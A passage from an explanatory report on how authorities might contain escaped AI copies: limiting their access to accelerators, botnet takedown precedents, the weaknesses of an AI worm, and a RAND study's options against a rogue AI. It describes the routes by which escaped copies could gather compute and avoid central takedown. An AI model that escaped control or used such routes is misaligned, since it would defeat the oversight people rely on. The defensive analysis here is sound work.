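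The authorities could, however, limit the population without finding it. Theft and fraud are hard to prevent, but it may be easier to stop the agents from spending the proceeds on accelerators. If the five companies that own most of the world's accelerators and the larger neoclouds refused customers they could not identify, escaped copies would lose access to most of the supply. Each server the copies added would also require another payment and increase their risk of discovery.

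The agents could still turn to gaming cards, shell companies or providers in countries with looser rules. Just 1% of the computing power that the five largest companies do not own would equal over 2,000 servers with eight B300s each. Restricting the supply could therefore keep escaped copies from competing with a large developer, but it probably couldn't stop them from existing. METR could be right that hidden copies would survive even if their numbers stayed small.

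### Many small devices

When copies run on television boxes and routers, there may be millions of owners to contact, few of whom know anything is wrong. Police have faced this problem for years with botnets. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada took down infrastructure behind four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, according to Reuters' *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* (2026). One of the four was Kimwolf, which Anthropic's researchers used to estimate how much computing power an AI worm might gather. Security researchers had first described another, Aisuru, in August 2024, about 19 months before the takedown.

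The three million figure counts devices that were infected, whether or not anyone has since cleaned them. In a typical takedown, police seize the servers or internet addresses that criminals use to send commands. For example, the US Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware* describes the seizure of a few dozen internet domains to disrupt SocksEscort, a network of thousands of hijacked routers. The criminals immediately lose control of the devices, and the owners can keep using them. But the devices still have the flaws that let the criminals in, so someone else can infect them again.

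Police went further against Emotet, a program that had infected more than 1.6 million computers by the time police in eight countries seized its servers in January 2021. In April they used those servers to remove it from victims' machines, but by November its operators were building it up again. There seems to be no good count of how many of the same computers the operators reinfected.

An AI worm whose copies all sent requests to one hosted model would be vulnerable to the same method. A worm that carried its own weights would have no central server to seize. It would be more like Sality, a botnet whose infected computers pass commands directly to one another. Sality had been active since 2003, and the US Justice Department, the security company CrowdStrike and others eventually disrupted it with a sinkhole. They added computers that looked like part of the botnet and drew its messages away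 from the criminals. This worked because the infected computers depended on messages from outside. A language model that could plan its own attacks might continue without them.

An AI worm would have weaknesses that Sality did not. Ordinary malware can be small enough to sit unnoticed on a computer for years, but a useful model needs gigabytes of memory and keeps the processor busy. On very cheap devices, it would also need a whole group of them to stay online. These weaknesses should make the worm easier to suppress than to eradicate. If internet providers restricted infected homes' connections, some families would lose normal internet access until they found and unplugged the infected device.

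### What if copies were everywhere?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had already spread around the world and threatened human survival. It considers three extreme options: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and the use of other AI tools against the rogue one.

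| Option | What it would take | Likely effect on the AI | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | About 150 nuclear explosions in space to cover a tenth of the world's land | Very uncertain, since buildings protect computers | Widespread damage to power and communications, and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Stopping internet routing | Control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably abroad | Could slow or stop its spread, unless it found other routes | Severe disruption to finance, industry and public safety |
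| Shutting down the domain name system | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them American | Small if the AI could use numerical addresses | Most websites unreachable after about a day |
| Disconnecting cables and exchange points | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Slower traffic, but no complete stop | Severe disruption, perhaps with whole regions cut off |
| Programs that use up computing power | New tools that can spread and adapt | Might deny the AI hardware | Clogged computers, and programs that may be hard to remove |
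| An AI that hunts the rogue AI | A new model with strong hacking skills | Might remove copies | Could itself escape control |

The pulse from a nuclear explosion in space creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, it could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would cut the strength of the pulse to about a tenth, and data centres may offer similar protection. The pulse would be more likely to damage the power grid. An AI that still depended on people to run power stations might then stop working, but people would also lose electricity and the communications they needed to respond. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

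An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, since the copies would stay on their machines. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as private connections and satellites. People would then have to find and remove the copies without using the internet.

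Vermeer considers AI tools more promising, though nobody has shown that they would work. The need for hardware would favour the defenders. A rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered machines while their owners tried to remove it, whereas a government could give its model entire data centres. But restrictions that kept the government's model under control might also make it too weak to win.

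The study leaves out cutting the power to individual data centres because that would not have a global effect. Vermeer thinks local measures like this would probably be better than a pulse where the targets are known. He also recommends that governments and companies plan together before a crisis, so that many countries could act locally at the same time.
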